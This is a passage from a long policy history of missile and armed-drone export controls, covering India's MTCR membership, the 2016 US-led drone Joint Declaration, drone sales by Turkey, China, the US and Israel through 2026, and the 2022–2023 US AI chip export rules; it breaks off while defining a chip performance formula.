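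India subscribed to the Code in early June 2016 and, with strong American support, became the MTCR's 35th member on 27 June. The rules had changed little since U. R. Rao denounced them, but India now built the engines that others had refused it and, as an exporter, could gain from belonging. According to an analysis published by the Carnegie Endowment (2023), India can expect to benefit as members relax controls on satellite trade with one another. Membership also gives India a veto over amendments, because members change the rules by consensus.

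India adopted the rules when it joined, but without much sign of trust. Bhandari, in a paper for the Council on Foreign Relations, writes that the American aim of keeping its technology a generation or two ahead of rivals "sits uncomfortably" with Indian interests. India's suspicion concerned rocket engines in 1992 and now concerns newer technologies.

In December 2025 Russia agreed to transfer to India the complete technology of another rocket engine, the semi-cryogenic RD-191M, according to Business Today's *Game-changer for ISRO* (2025). The guidelines still contain a presumption against such a transfer, but both countries now belong to the regime, and the American sanctions law exempts exports that a member government has approved.

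## 2015–2017: The United States proposes principles for selling armed drones

The 1987 missile rules also covered drones, most of which were then one-way targets that resembled missiles more than aircraft. By 2015 the United States was flying armed drones that could circle for a day and return to base. The largest, such as the MQ-9 Reaper, still fell into Category I, so their export faced a strong presumption of denial.

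The United States was often stricter than the rules required. The CNAS paper *Drone Proliferation* (Catalano Ewers, Fish and colleagues, 2017) reports that the country had approved armed drones for only two buyers, Britain and Italy, and that Italy had waited four years for an answer. *Norms Needed to Regulate Use of Armed Drones* (Gormley, 2017) also lists France, the Netherlands and Spain, but according to the CNAS paper, those three could buy only unarmed versions. In 2014 the Obama administration refused to let Jordan buy the unarmed Predator XP, which was small enough to fall outside Category I, although Jordan already flew American F-16s and received more than $300 million a year in American military aid. By 2016 satellite images showed a Chinese CH-4, a drone comparable to the Reaper, at a Jordanian air base.

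### The national policy of February 2015

On 17 February 2015 the US government adopted a new export policy for military drones. It kept the policy secret but published a summary, the State Department's *U.S. Export Policy for Military Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2015). Officials would judge each sale separately, and could require the buyer to give assurances about how it would use the drones and to accept monitoring afterwards. Every buyer also had to agree to four principles: to obey international law, to use force only where it had a lawful basis such as self-defence, to refrain from unlawful surveillance or force against its own population, and, "as appropriate", to train its operators to reduce unintended harm.

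Buyers had to accept these principles as a condition of purchase. According to the law firm Steptoe's *New assurances for exports of military unmanned aerial systems*, from 25 March 2015 a foreign buyer had to sign a set text before an American company could obtain a permanent export licence. DSCA, the Pentagon agency that handles government-to-government arms sales, issued matching instructions in its *Note on Principles of Use of Military Unmanned Aerial Systems*.

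Many news reports said the policy loosened restrictions. Rachel Stohl, an arms control analyst at the Stimson Center in Washington, argued in the Arms Control Association's *Exercising Restraint?* (2015) that it removed no existing restriction and mostly made the old practice easier to follow. Stohl also asked how the United States would enforce the principles, and whether it would comply with them itself.

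American officials said their own strikes followed the same principles, but outsiders had little means of checking. The government did not publish a tally until July 2016. It reported 473 strikes outside areas of active hostilities between 2009 and 2015 and estimated that they had killed 64 to 116 civilians. Independent organisations estimated 200 to 900.

### From a draft to a declaration

In the 2015 summary, the United States had promised to work with other countries on similar standards. In August 2016 the State Department sent allies a one-page draft. A delegation led by Brian Nilsson, the official in charge of defence trade controls, then sought support for it at a conference in Geneva on the Arms Trade Treaty, the first binding treaty on the trade in conventional weapons. Defense News' *US seeking global armed drone export rules* (2016) reported the plan and quoted from the draft.

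The text became weaker within weeks. In an opinion article for Defense News, *New draft on drone export rules more problematic than original* (2016), Stohl counted nine additions and four rewrites in a revised version obtained from foreign diplomats. For example, "appropriate transparency measures" in the August draft became "appropriate voluntary transparency measures" in the final text. On 5 October the United States and 44 other countries issued it as a Joint Declaration on how states should export and use armed drones. The declaration's preamble warns that misuse of armed drones could fuel conflict, terrorism and organised crime, but adds that none of its five principles should undermine a state's legitimate interest in making, exporting or acquiring them.

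The first principle is that international law applies to the use of armed drones. It addresses users more than sellers, and the law already applied to them, but the principle makes it harder for signatories to argue that drones are a special case. Governments disagreed about what the law permits, especially when a state kills suspected terrorists far from any battlefield, and the principle does not settle that dispute.

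The second principle recognises the importance of "responsible export" in line with existing, relevant norms of arms control and disarmament. It does not name the norms, so each seller decides which are relevant. The Arms Trade Treaty is far more specific. It forbids a sale if the seller knows the buyer will use the weapons for genocide, crimes against humanity or attacks on civilians, and it requires the seller to assess the risk of other serious abuses.

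The third principle comes closest to a duty. Under it, sellers should act consistently with the principles of existing export control regimes, "taking into account" how well the buyer has kept its relevant international commitments. A signatory would therefore have to examine the buyer's record. But the text does not define what record would rule out a sale, so a government could find the record poor, sell the drones anyway and still comply.

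In the fourth principle, signatories recognise the importance of reporting their exports through existing channels, chiefly the United Nations Register of Conventional Arms, to which governments report arms transfers each year. Reporting is voluntary, applies "where appropriate" and is subject to national security concerns, so a seller could report nothing without breaking the principle.

In the fifth, the signatories resolve to continue discussing how states can transfer and use drones responsibly. They undertook nothing else, and the text sets no date, place or goal for these discussions. Article 36 (2017), a British campaign group, concluded that the declaration "does not contain commitments".

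The omissions are clearest beside the American policy of the year before.

| Subject | US policy, February 2015 | Joint Declaration, October 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| International law | Buyer must agree to obey it | Signatories recognise that it applies |
| Grounds for using force | Only with a lawful basis | Not mentioned |
| Use against the buyer's own population | No unlawful surveillance or force | Not mentioned |
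| Training of operators | Required "as appropriate" | Not mentioned |
| Checks after the sale | Possible assurances and monitoring | Not mentioned |
| Reporting of exports | Not mentioned | Voluntary |

### Who signed

The declaration had 45 signatories at its launch, including the United States. *U.S. Seeks Rules for Armed Drones Trade* (Jensen, 2016) gives 44 for that day, apparently leaving out the United States, and 48 by late October. The final figure was 53, according to *The Arms Trade Treaty and Drones* (Stohl and Dick, 2018). That is a little over a quarter of the UN's members, not far short of the third that Finnemore and Sikkink give as the usual tipping point for a norm.

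The absence of China, Israel, Russia, India and France mattered more than the number of signatories. Nilsson said that his department had engaged extensively with China and Israel and had also talked to Russia, which he considered a minor exporter. The United States was the only signatory that had so far delivered an armed drone to another country. Most of the others were promising restraint in a trade they did not take part in, and they could still buy from sellers that had not signed. Nigeria, which signed, already had Chinese armed drones.

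Some governments may have signed the declaration without agreeing with its text. Governments told Stohl that they were under "tremendous political pressure" to support the Obama administration even if they disagreed with the language. Some feared that the declaration would legitimise earlier American strikes, because signing it implied that a country already used drones responsibly.

### Why Israel distrusted the proposal

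Israel had the most to lose, having made over 60 percent of the world's drone transfers in the previous three decades, mostly of unarmed drones. Defense News' *Israel wary of US armed drone initiative* (2016) reported that Israeli officials and executives were sceptical a month before the launch. Ya'akov Amidror, a former national security adviser, expected little benefit unless China, Russia and Iran took part. Tal Inbar, a drone specialist at an Israeli research institute, blamed America's limits on its own exports for the rise of Chinese strike drones. Inbar also wondered why the president was proposing rules now, after American drone attacks had risen steeply during his two terms.

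Executives saw the proposal as one more attempt to restrain Israeli competitors. They cited American demands that Israel spend less of its military aid at home, and American lobbying in Germany, which was considering Israel's Heron TP drone in a deal worth perhaps $650 million. After the launch, industry sources told Haaretz that the declaration was another attempt to damage Israeli exports, according to The Jewish Press (2016). They also pointed to India's admission to the Missile Technology Control Regime that summer, which had removed barriers to American drone sales there. UAS Vision reported that India then sought to buy Predators rather than Israeli models.

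The German and Indian cases show that American firms and officials were competing hard with Israel, but they are weak evidence about the declaration's purpose, which would not have stopped any Israeli sales. The executives had more reason to fear the detailed standards that were supposed to follow. Even the voluntary reporting was awkward for Israel, because its government did not admit to having combat drones. "From our perspective, the subject is classified," one official said. An executive said that Israel could not openly refuse its closest ally, and hoped it would "let the clock run out" on Obama's presidency.

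### Objections and replies

Stohl's main complaint was that the declaration set a lower standard than American law and policy, so American companies would face stricter rules than their competitors. Nilsson told Defense News that several governments had also said the text lowered standards. The department had answered that it was "setting a bar for working towards having the standards", and many of those governments then signed.

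The declaration itself did not worsen the position of American companies, because the 2015 policy already bound them and their foreign competitors were no freer after October 2016 than before. It would do harm only if governments treated its low standard as final. Stohl predicted this, arguing that a government that could "check the box" on drone standards would have little reason to negotiate stricter ones. Nilsson's answer therefore depended on the success of the talks he was promising.

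Lin-Greenberg (2016), in *New Declaration on UAV Exports Unlikely to Reduce Drone Proliferation*, warned that critics in the United States could use the principle about a buyer's record to oppose or delay sales to Saudi Arabia or Jordan, which would then buy from China or Israel. Because buyers could turn to other suppliers, Lin-Greenberg thought the declaration could do little to limit the supply of armed drones. Deptula (2016), a retired US Air Force general, called agreements without the key nations "self-defeating".

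Nilsson accepted this as "a fair criticism" but noted that the Missile Technology Control Regime has merit even though most governments do not belong to it either. However, the seven founders of the missile regime were among the main sources of the parts and know-how that they agreed to withhold, whereas the drone declaration covered almost no sellers. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official who co-wrote the CNAS paper, offered a better defence. Horowitz argued that a process meant to halt the spread of drones was unlikely to succeed, but that one meant to encourage responsible export and use might. Even that process, Horowitz added, might eventually need all the exporters to take part.

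Others thought the purpose was to hold foreign sellers to the restrictions that American firms already faced. Defense News described the August draft in those terms, and a State Department official, explaining the department's interest in a global standard, listed "economic security" among the American interests at stake. Nilsson replied that the United States was not trying to discourage other countries' industries. Horowitz thought a reputation for responsible exports might win customers for other sellers, though he expected them to hesitate if they feared losing their markets.

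American companies would certainly have gained if Israel and China had accepted the conditions of 2015. But as with the missile rules, the United States had first imposed the conditions on itself and lost customers as a result. It then let the declaration become too weak to handicap anyone, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to capture the market. This weakness also made the declaration poor evidence of sincerity, because countries gave up nothing by signing it.

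### What became of the talks

The State Department planned to convene the signatories in spring 2017 to negotiate detailed standards. It modeled this process on the Hague Code of Conduct on ballistic missiles. According to Nilsson, that code began with a small group that agreed on principles and worked out the details later. Countries that signed the drone principles early would get "a seat at the table".

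Donald Trump's election a month after the launch left the plan without its sponsors. On 27 February 2017 a British minister told Parliament that there was no date for formal consultations and that Britain had no proposals to offer (Parallel Parliament, *Unmanned Air Vehicles*, 2017). In August Gormley wrote that the first meeting had been delayed until the summer and might be delayed again.

By September a small group led by the United States was drafting more detailed standards, according to Just Security's *Global group civil society organizations raise concerns U.S.-led drone export initiative*. Campaigners feared that these too would be weak. In Amnesty International's *The development of international standards on the export and subsequent use* (2017), they asked for a process open to all countries, independent assessments of each buyer's human rights record, and ways to verify compliance.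 Stohl and Dick reported in August 2018 that the work had stalled. That December the British government was still discussing "best practice standards" with other countries and could not say when the talks would end, according to a second ministerial answer, Parallel Parliament's *Unmanned Air Vehicles* (2018).

No signatory is known to have changed its export law or refused a sale because of the declaration. Governments seldom announce the sales they turn down, so a refusal would be easy to miss. The refusal of Jordan's request became public only because an American congressman, Duncan Hunter, protested. Britain is the clearest case of a signatory that saw no need to change. When asked about new standards, its minister said that British controls on drones were already "robust". Governments began to report drone transfers more explicitly, but Britain had been doing so since 2007, and the formal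 change came from a UN expert group, which recommended in 2016 that the arms register name unmanned combat aircraft.

By early February 2017 Israel, one of the main sellers outside the declaration, had reportedly eased its restrictions on exporting military drones to make its companies more competitive, according to the Center for the Study of the Drone's *Weekly Roundup 2/6/17* (2017). Israeli firms could now sell to various countries that had been off limits, provided the buyers signed strict agreements on use.

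## 2018–2026: Rival sellers gain ground and Washington loosens its drone rules

In 2017, the year Israel eased its drone export rules, the United States asked the other members of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) to relax the rule against selling large drones. By then China was selling armed drones across the Middle East, and Turkey would soon overtake it.

### Counting the sales

Molly Campbell's *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (CNAS, 2024) lists 633 transfers of military drones of all sizes between 1995 and 1 September 2023. Each deal counts as one transfer, whether it is a sale, a lease, a gift or a buyer's resale, so an order for two drones counts as much as an order for fifty. From 2018 onwards, Turkey, China and the United States made 69 sales of armed drones to 40 countries. Turkey made 65 percent of them, China 26 percent and the United States 8 percent.

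Michael Boyle and Wojtek Wolfe, political scientists at Rutgers University, counted sales of both armed and unarmed military drones from 2001 to 2023 in *Diplomatic Drones?* (2026), a Cambridge University Press journal article summarised by India's World. They used SIPRI's arms transfers database and excluded commercial drones, the smallest models and loitering munitions, which are drones that destroy themselves when they hit a target. Five countries made 275 of the 294 sales. The table compares their figures with CNAS's totals for armed drones, as reported in JNS's *Israel the world leader in kamikaze drone sales, study finds*.

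| Seller | Armed-drone deals, 1995–2023 (CNAS) | All military drone deals, 2001–2023 (Boyle and Wolfe) |
|---|---|---|
| Turkey | 47 | 42 |
| China | 34 | 39 |
| United States | 12 | 82 |
| Iran | 8 | 11 |
| Israel | Not listed | 101 |

The United States and Israel lead the second count because most of the drones they sold were unarmed. Turkey is listed with more armed deals than total deals, probably because the two datasets define a deal differently.

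Neither column gives the number of aircraft. CSIS ChinaPower's *Drone Transfers Data* shows that China exported 181 drones between 2008 and 2018, 163 of which could carry out strikes. The campaign group Drone Wars UK counts the countries that operate armed drones of the Reaper and Bayraktar type. It found 48 in *Armed Drone Proliferation* (2025) and lists 54 in *States operating armed MALE drones* (2026), updated this November. Since the start of 2021, 24 countries have acquired their first armed drones from Turkey.

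### Restrictive, industrial and hegemonic sellers

Boyle and Wolfe sorted the five main sellers into three categories from an older SIPRI study of the arms trade. A restrictive exporter sells to a small circle of allies and worries about regional stability. An industrial exporter sells for profit in any region. A hegemonic exporter sells to gain influence over the buyer and adds equipment and services that make it expensive to switch suppliers.

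To classify each seller, Boyle and Wolfe recorded whether, within three years of a sale, the buyer also acquired radars, crewed aircraft, electronic warfare equipment or counter-drone systems. They also looked for agreements on training, joint operations or joint production.

Turkey sold counter-drone systems to every country that bought its drones, and China sold them to 85 percent of its drone customers. The United States, Israel and Iran did so in half of their sales or fewer. Turkey made training agreements with about 24 percent of its buyers, compared with about 2 percent for the United States and Israel. Boyle and Wolfe therefore classed Turkey, China and, less firmly, Iran as hegemonic exporters. They classed Israel as industrial and the United States as restrictive, despite its superior technology. They attributed American restraint partly to the MTCR and partly to successive administrations'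 political choice to limit risks to regional stability instead of defending market share.

The sales do not fit the categories neatly. Only 38 of the 82 American sales went to NATO members. The United States also sold crewed aircraft to the buyer in 60 percent of cases, the kind of bundling Boyle and Wolfe expect from a hegemonic exporter. They treat joint production as typical of Israel, but Turkey agreed to it slightly more often, in 38 percent of sales against Israel's 36. They concede that a later deal may have been unrelated to the drones. Their finding that the United States held back is better supported than the typology because CNAS, using different counting rules, also found few armed American sales.

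### Did American refusals send buyers elsewhere?

The best evidence that American refusals sent buyers to China comes from the Middle East. The United States had refused to sell large armed drones to the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia. According to CSIS ChinaPower, those two countries took 41 percent of the drones that China exported up to 2018. The link is clearer still for Jordan, which bought Chinese drones after the United States turned it down in 2014 and was so unhappy with them that it reportedly put them up for sale. The Washington Institute's *How Washington's Drone Policy Is Catching Up to Reality* (2025), by two former Pentagon officials, lists Egypt and Iraq as other American partners that bought from China.

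Turkey's success is harder to blame on the MTCR, because Turkey is a member. Its best-selling drone, the Bayraktar TB2, carries about 150 kg, far below the 500 kg at which the presumption of denial begins. American companies could have sold drones of that size without breaking MTCR rules. Washington also refused Jordan out of its own caution, not because of the MTCR.

Rival sellers also compete on price. Boyle and Wolfe report that Chinese companies sell drones broadly similar to American models for 50 to 75 percent less. Turkish drones generally cost less or perform better than rival models, according to Crisis Group's *Türkiye's Growing Drone Exports* (2023). Croatia ordered six TB2s, with weapons and training, for around $95 million, or about $16 million each. Qatar's order for eight American MQ-9Bs, a newer version of the Reaper, is estimated at $1.96 billion, or $245 million each. The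 MQ-9B is a much larger aircraft and the Qatari price covers more equipment, but the gap is large enough to explain why Togo and Burkina Faso bought Turkish drones even though Washington had not refused to sell them American ones.

The Turkish drones also arrive sooner. Poland, a NATO member that could buy from either country, received its first TB2s about 16 months after ordering them and expects its first MQ-9Bs about 25 months after signing. Denmark ordered MQ-9Bs in 2025 for delivery in 2028 and 2029. Azerbaijan ordered TB2s in June 2020 and used them in a war that autumn.

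Washington loosened its rule in July 2020, but Campbell found that the United States still rarely exported armed drones over the next three years. This suggests that the rule was not the main obstacle to sales, though the evidence is weak because large arms deals take years and President Joe Biden paused a sale to the UAE after taking office in 2021. Still, American refusals to sell seem to explain much of China's early trade with the Gulf states but little of Turkey's later trade with Africa, Central Asia and eastern Europe.

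### Washington changes the rule

The Trump administration first tried to change the rule by agreement with the MTCR's other members. It presented a paper to them in 2017 and a formal proposal in March 2018. Under the proposal, drones below a certain maximum speed would move from Category I to Category II and so escape the presumption of denial. According to the Congressional Research Service, advocates of the change argued that foreign manufacturers were eroding American manufacturers' competitive advantage.

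In April 2018 the administration also replaced Obama's 2015 drone policy with its own, which kept the presumption of denial. Buyers still had to accept technology safeguards, and buyers of Category I drones had to consult Washington periodically about how they used them. The administration revised its MTCR proposal several times to meet other members' objections but did not win the consensus an amendment requires.

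On 24 July 2020 the State Department announced that the United States would treat "a carefully selected subset" of Category I drones, those that cannot fly faster than 800 km/h, as Category II. The MTCR's text did not change, because the other members had declined to add such a speed limit. The United States instead adopted the limit as its own interpretation of the text. The Commerce Department changed its licensing rules to match in January 2021.

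In *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules*, an Arms Control Association article, Kimball (2020) wrote that the decision followed "years of lobbying" by major American weapons manufacturers. The decision covered drones including General Atomics' Predator and Reaper and Northrop Grumman's Global Hawk. The White House said the old standards gave an unfair advantage to countries outside the MTCR, hurt American industry and left allies with inferior equipment. The first complaint applies to China, which is outside the MTCR, but not to Turkey, which is a member.

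The 800 km/h threshold invites suspicion because it eases exports of America's own best-known drones, but it also has a technical justification. Most cruise missiles fly faster than that, and military planners generally regard faster delivery vehicles as more effective, so the limit separates slow surveillance drones from the weapons that most worried the MTCR's founders. It also gave American firms no privilege over others, since any member could read the rules the same way.

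The Biden administration kept the 2020 policy and added National Security Memorandum 28 in January 2025. The memorandum gave officials more discretion to approve Category I exports to certain partners, case by case. It covered missiles as well as drones, but kept the presumption of denial and excluded factories and production technology. The Washington Institute's analysis attributes the loosening under both presidents to bipartisan concern about China's growing arms exports. Neither the analysis nor CSIS mentions lobbying over the memorandum.

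The second Trump administration went further on 15 September 2025, when the State Department announced that it would review requests for drones much as it reviews requests for crewed fighter aircraft. The United States had kept piloted aircraft out of the missile rules in 1987, and now it in effect exempted its drones too. Officials still judge each sale under the general American policy on arms transfers, which takes proliferation into account, but they no longer start from a presumption of denial.

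The department openly gave commercial reasons for the change. It said the change would "advance U.S. competitiveness abroad" and told Congress it would open new markets (Kuramitsu, 2025, *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*). An unnamed official told Reuters that the United States would become "the premier drone provider" instead of leaving that position to Turkey and China.

Industry's role is easier to trace here than in the earlier changes. In February 2025 Dave Alexander, president of General Atomics' aircraft division, said the company was pursuing a large Saudi sale "hard" and that the sale could create tens of thousands of American jobs, according to Defense News' *General Atomics eyes huge MQ-9 sale to Saudi Arabia* (2025). In May a company spokesman told Breaking Defense that General Atomics had been discussing as many as 200 aircraft with the Saudi government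 and the White House "for quite some time". Saudi Arabia requested more than 100 MQ-9s that spring. According to Reuters' *US reinterprets arms control pact to ease military drone exports* (2025), the September decision cleared the way for that sale and would also benefit two other American manufacturers, Kratos and Anduril.

It is unclear why the Saudi sale needed the 2025 policy, because the 2020 policy had already exempted drones as slow as the MQ-9 from the presumption of denial. The State Department had also approved Qatar's purchase of eight armed MQ-9Bs in March 2025, six months before the new policy. The reason may be partly administrative. Tom Karako, who directs missile defence research at CSIS, writes that the State Department's nonproliferation offices wrote the instructions for applying the 2020 policy, and that the resulting process added delays and conditions. The 2025 policy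 also removed the speed limit, which may matter more for jet-powered drones that fly alongside fighters than for the MQ-9.

The United States loosened its drone export rules to win back customers it had lost by being strict. The change weakens trust in the next American rule, because it confirms that Washington's restraint depended on having few competitors.

### Was the old rule obsolete?

Karako thinks the MTCR did "tremendous good" in its early decades, when a few Western countries controlled most of the relevant technology. He also says it arguably helped their defence industries at the expense of the Soviet bloc, which is close to what the MTCR's critics had always alleged. Today Iran and North Korea, which the rules were meant to hold back, supply drones and missiles to Russia. Many states can make precise weapons that do damage without a nuclear warhead, so owning a missile is weaker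 evidence of a government's nuclear ambitions than it was in 1987.

On this view the presumption of denial has become self-defeating, because it encouraged Turkey, South Korea and Israel to build up their own industries and let China in as a supplier. Karako says China does not attach American-style conditions on use. In the CSIS panel discussion *MTCR Reform* (2025), his colleague Kari Bingen added that foreign sales give American companies money for research and spare the US government from being their only customer. Karako answered the objection that Washington was abandoning restraint altogether by pointing out that fighter aircraft sales still carry conditions on human rights and the protection of technology.

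This argument partly overstates the harm the rule did. Israel had been the leading drone exporter for decades, so American restrictions can hardly have created its industry. Karako also blames the MTCR for Ukraine flying Turkish rather than American drones when Russia invaded in February 2022. But when American senators and General Atomics later urged Washington to send Reapers, US officials and Ukrainian pilots replied that Russian air defences would shoot them down. Washington also feared that Russia would capture the technology, and treating the drones as aircraft would not remove either concern.

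Kimball reported in 2020 that the Arms Control Association's main concern was that other states would follow the American example and sidestep the rules. Rachel Stohl, a member of the association's board, told reporters that the decision put economic benefits ahead of security and human rights. She also doubted that it would bring many sales, because buyers increasingly wanted smaller drones that the presumption of denial had never covered. Senator Bob Menendez, then the senior Democrat on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, warned that American weapons would reach governments that abuse human rights. Saudi Arabia and the UAE, two likely beneficiaries, had carried out air strikes that hit civilian targets in Yemen.

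Turkey's exports since 2020 give some support to the fear that other sellers would imitate the United States. Its larger drone, the Akinci, can carry well over 500 kg, a Category I payload. Turkey has delivered it to buyers including Mali, Burkina Faso, Ethiopia and Morocco. Like the Reaper, the Akinci flies well below 800 km/h, so the American reading of the rules would permit these sales. Turkey might have made them anyway, but that reading makes it harder for Washington to object.

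In February 2018 Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, warned that relaxing the rules for drones could legitimise relaxing them for ballistic and cruise missiles with conventional warheads. His worry is no longer only theoretical. Biden's 2025 memorandum applied to missiles as well as drones, and Karako mainly criticises the September decision for leaving missiles out. A bill in Congress would end the presumption of denial for NATO members, other major allies and the countries of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership. The original danger from drones, however, looks smaller than some experts feared. In reports of 2014 and 2018, RAND, an American research organisation, played down the risk that hostile states would turn drones into cruise missiles.

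A Washington Institute paper welcomes the September decision as overdue, but argues that Washington should agree strict nonproliferation terms with each buyer and monitor the results. Competing with China in drone sales "is not, in itself, a strategy", it says. The proposal would restore some of the leverage that Washington had under the presumption of denial, which gave buyers a reason to offer assurances. When officials judge every request on its merits, the strength of the conditions depends on how much the administration in office wants the sale.

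### Sales since, and the regime in 2026

American sales have grown, mostly to allies. By July 2026 General Atomics had signed MQ-9B deals worth $12 billion, according to Shephard's *How the evolving MQ-9B is opening new markets for GA-ASI*. Britain and Belgium already fly the aircraft, and Poland, Germany, Denmark and Canada have ordered it. India signed for 31 in October 2024, but a trade dispute with Washington has since put that deal in doubt. Taiwan received the first two of four in mid-2026, apparently unarmed. Most of these orders came before the latest rule change in September 2025, so they provide little evidence of its effect.

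Results in the Gulf are mixed. AP reported that Qatar sought MQ-9Bs under Biden without success before the Trump administration approved them in March 2025. The UAE won approval for armed drones in 2020 but had not signed a contract by November 2025, when Alexander said that Washington had just removed some conditions. By then the Saudi talks covered up to 130 MQ-9Bs and as many as 200 Gambits, the company's jet-powered combat drones, according to Breaking Defense's *Saudis could buy up to 200 CCA drones, in addition to MQ-9s*.

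Saudi Arabia is not known to have signed for either. In September 2026 the State Department did approve a sale of F-35 fighters to the kingdom, as Reuters' *US clears way for $24.3 billion fighter jet sale to Saudi Arabia* (2026) reported. Drone Wars UK's November 2026 entry for Saudi Arabia lists only Chinese and Turkish drones. The kingdom signed a large contract for Akincis in 2023 and later agreed to produce them at home with Baykar, the Turkish manufacturer. A group of Saudi naval personnel completed Akinci training this September. Washington may have become willing to sell too late to displace Turkey there, though the Saudis could well buy drones from both countries.

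Other members of the MTCR opposed the American changes, at least at first. In 2020 close allies asked Washington not to reinterpret the rules on its own, according to Shephard's *Allies remonstrated with US on new UAV export policy*. Stohl, a critic of the decision, described the opposition among them as "great and widespread". European members still bought the drones.

The State Department still calls the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) an important part of American security policy. The regime's members, who include Russia and the United States, find it hard to agree on amendments. SIPRI notes that no binding agreement deals specifically with armed drones, that the MTCR covers only part of the threat, and that the war in Ukraine has made consensus harder to reach. Arms Control Today's *Revitalizing the Missile Technology Control Regime* also calls for reform, but with responsibility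 shared among countries around the world.

The ban on exporting factories for Category I items is now the part of the rules under most strain. In January 2026 General Atomics signed a memorandum with the Emirati company Calidus to collaborate on the "prospective co-production" of MQ-9Bs and Gambits in the UAE (GA-ASI 2026). If the plan goes ahead, the United States and Turkey, both MTCR members, will be helping two Gulf states outside the regime build drones of a size the 1987 rules were written to keep scarce.

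## 2022–2024: The United States restricts AI chips and asks allies to follow

While Washington was loosening its drone rules, it was writing much stricter ones for AI chips, another product in which American companies led. On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to require a licence for selling the most powerful ones to China, and warned exporters that it would refuse most applications. It acted alone at first, then began trying to persuade the allies whose companies supply the chip factories to adopt similar rules.

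### Who makes AI chips

An AI chip is a processor that does a huge number of simple multiplications at once, which make up most of the work of training and running an AI model. Companies that design these chips rarely manufacture them. Nvidia, based in California, designs most of them and pays TSMC in Taiwan to make them. TSMC uses machines from American, Dutch and Japanese suppliers.

| Stage | Leading companies | Approximate share |
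|---|---|---|
| Designing AI chips | Nvidia (US), then AMD (US) | Nvidia 80–95% |
| Making the most advanced processors | TSMC (Taiwan), Samsung (South Korea) | Taiwan 92%, South Korea 8% |
| High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the chip | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | 50%, 40% and 10% |
| Extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the finest circuits | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% |
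| Machines that coat and develop silicon wafers | Tokyo Electron (Japan) | About 90% |

These are industry estimates, mostly for 2022 and 2023, though the manufacturing shares describe factory capacity in 2019. Estimates for Nvidia vary with whether the analyst counts chips such as those Google designs mainly for its own data centres. Nearly every advanced factory also relies on three American equipment makers, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA.

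Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compared the AI supply chain with the trade in nuclear goods. Each dual-use item on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. Nearly all the states that could have defeated a chip rule were also American allies or partners. Buyers were concentrated too. According to Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, the United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power behind the most advanced AI systems. China was therefore both Nvidia's largest foreign market and America's main rival in AI.

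### The October 2022 rule

In its 2022 rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, BIS said China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, improve the design of nuclear weapons and missiles, and track its own citizens. The rule created a new class of controlled chip, required a licence to send one to China, and set a presumption of denial for most applications. BIS expected about 1,600 more applications a year. The rule also restricted machines for making advanced chips and required Americans to obtain a licence before helping Chinese factories produce them. Senior officials hailed it as a paradigm shift in export policy towards China, according to Steptoe's *BIS Issues Expansive New Rules Targeting China*.

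A chip fell into the new class if it exceeded limits on both how fast it calculated and how fast it exchanged data with other chips. BIS set the first limit at 4,800 on a scale that multiplies calculation speed by the number of bits in each operation. The A100, then the best-selling AI chip of the American company Nvidia, scored 4,992, just above that limit.

The licence requirement applied to every buyer in China, civilian or military. BIS argued that it could no longer tell the two apart because China deliberately merges its civilian and defence industries. The main exception was for equipment going to factories in China owned by American or allied companies. BIS would judge those applications case by case.

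### How American law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

Most AI chips never pass through the United States, so BIS relied on the foreign direct product rule, which brings a foreign-made item under American export law if it was made with American technology. The version BIS wrote for AI chips applies under two conditions. The first is that the chip exceeds the performance limits and is either the direct product of certain American technology or software or made in a factory whose essential equipment is such a product. The second is that the seller knows the chip, or a computer or component that will contain it, is going to China.

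Suppose a firm in Shanghai designs a chip with American software and asks TSMC to make it in Taiwan on American machines. No American company sells the chip, but TSMC still needs an American licence to ship it to Shanghai. The Shanghai firm may also need one to send its own design to TSMC, because BIS also controlled exports from China of chip technology that Chinese companies developed with American software.

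The missile rules had needed the consent of other suppliers, but BIS could restrain TSMC without Taiwan's consent because every advanced chip factory needed American tools. TSMC's compliance is therefore evidence of American leverage, but we can infer little from it about whether anyone in Taiwan believed the stated purpose.

This leverage could shrink if foreign companies stopped using American parts and software. Several commenters warned of this in public comments to BIS. One asked BIS to exempt less sensitive goods. Another suggested that, if allies did not adopt similar controls, BIS should temporarily license civilian sales that foreign competitors could easily replace. BIS refused the first request and responded to the second by promising to keep the rules under review.

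### The 2023 revision

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) recounts that Nvidia quickly made new chips for China, the A800 and H800, to comply with the rule. The A800 calculated as fast as the A100 but exchanged data with other chips at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600, which put it below the second limit. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) cites the Chinese company DeepSeek as evidence that AI developers can work around hardware restrictions. But DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, so the gap in the 2022 rule also contributed to its success.

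BIS closed that gap in October 2023 with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The rule dropped the limit on data exchange and relied on calculating speed, so the H800 now needed a licence. It also added a limit on performance density, a chip's computing power divided by its area, since a buyer could otherwise combine many small chips that each fell below the speed limit.

The revision extended the licence requirement beyond China and Macau to more than forty other countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. It also covered the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. BIS would usually approve sales to most of the added countries, but it wanted to see the orders because chips were reaching China through third countries. The revision was the first step towards the worldwide licensing plan of January 2025.

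BIS still had few means of checking where chips went after a sale. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists what officials would need to be able to do for the controls to work: verify who is using a chip, detect diversion through other countries, and stop Chinese firms from renting equivalent computing power or combining weaker chips. The controls do not give officials any of these abilities. In 2023, BIS said it shared the concern about renting and asked for comments. So an American company could not sell the chips to a Chinese customer but could often still rent out time on them, which suited American cloud providers.

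### Working out a chip's score

The 2023 rule defines total processing performance (TPP) as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

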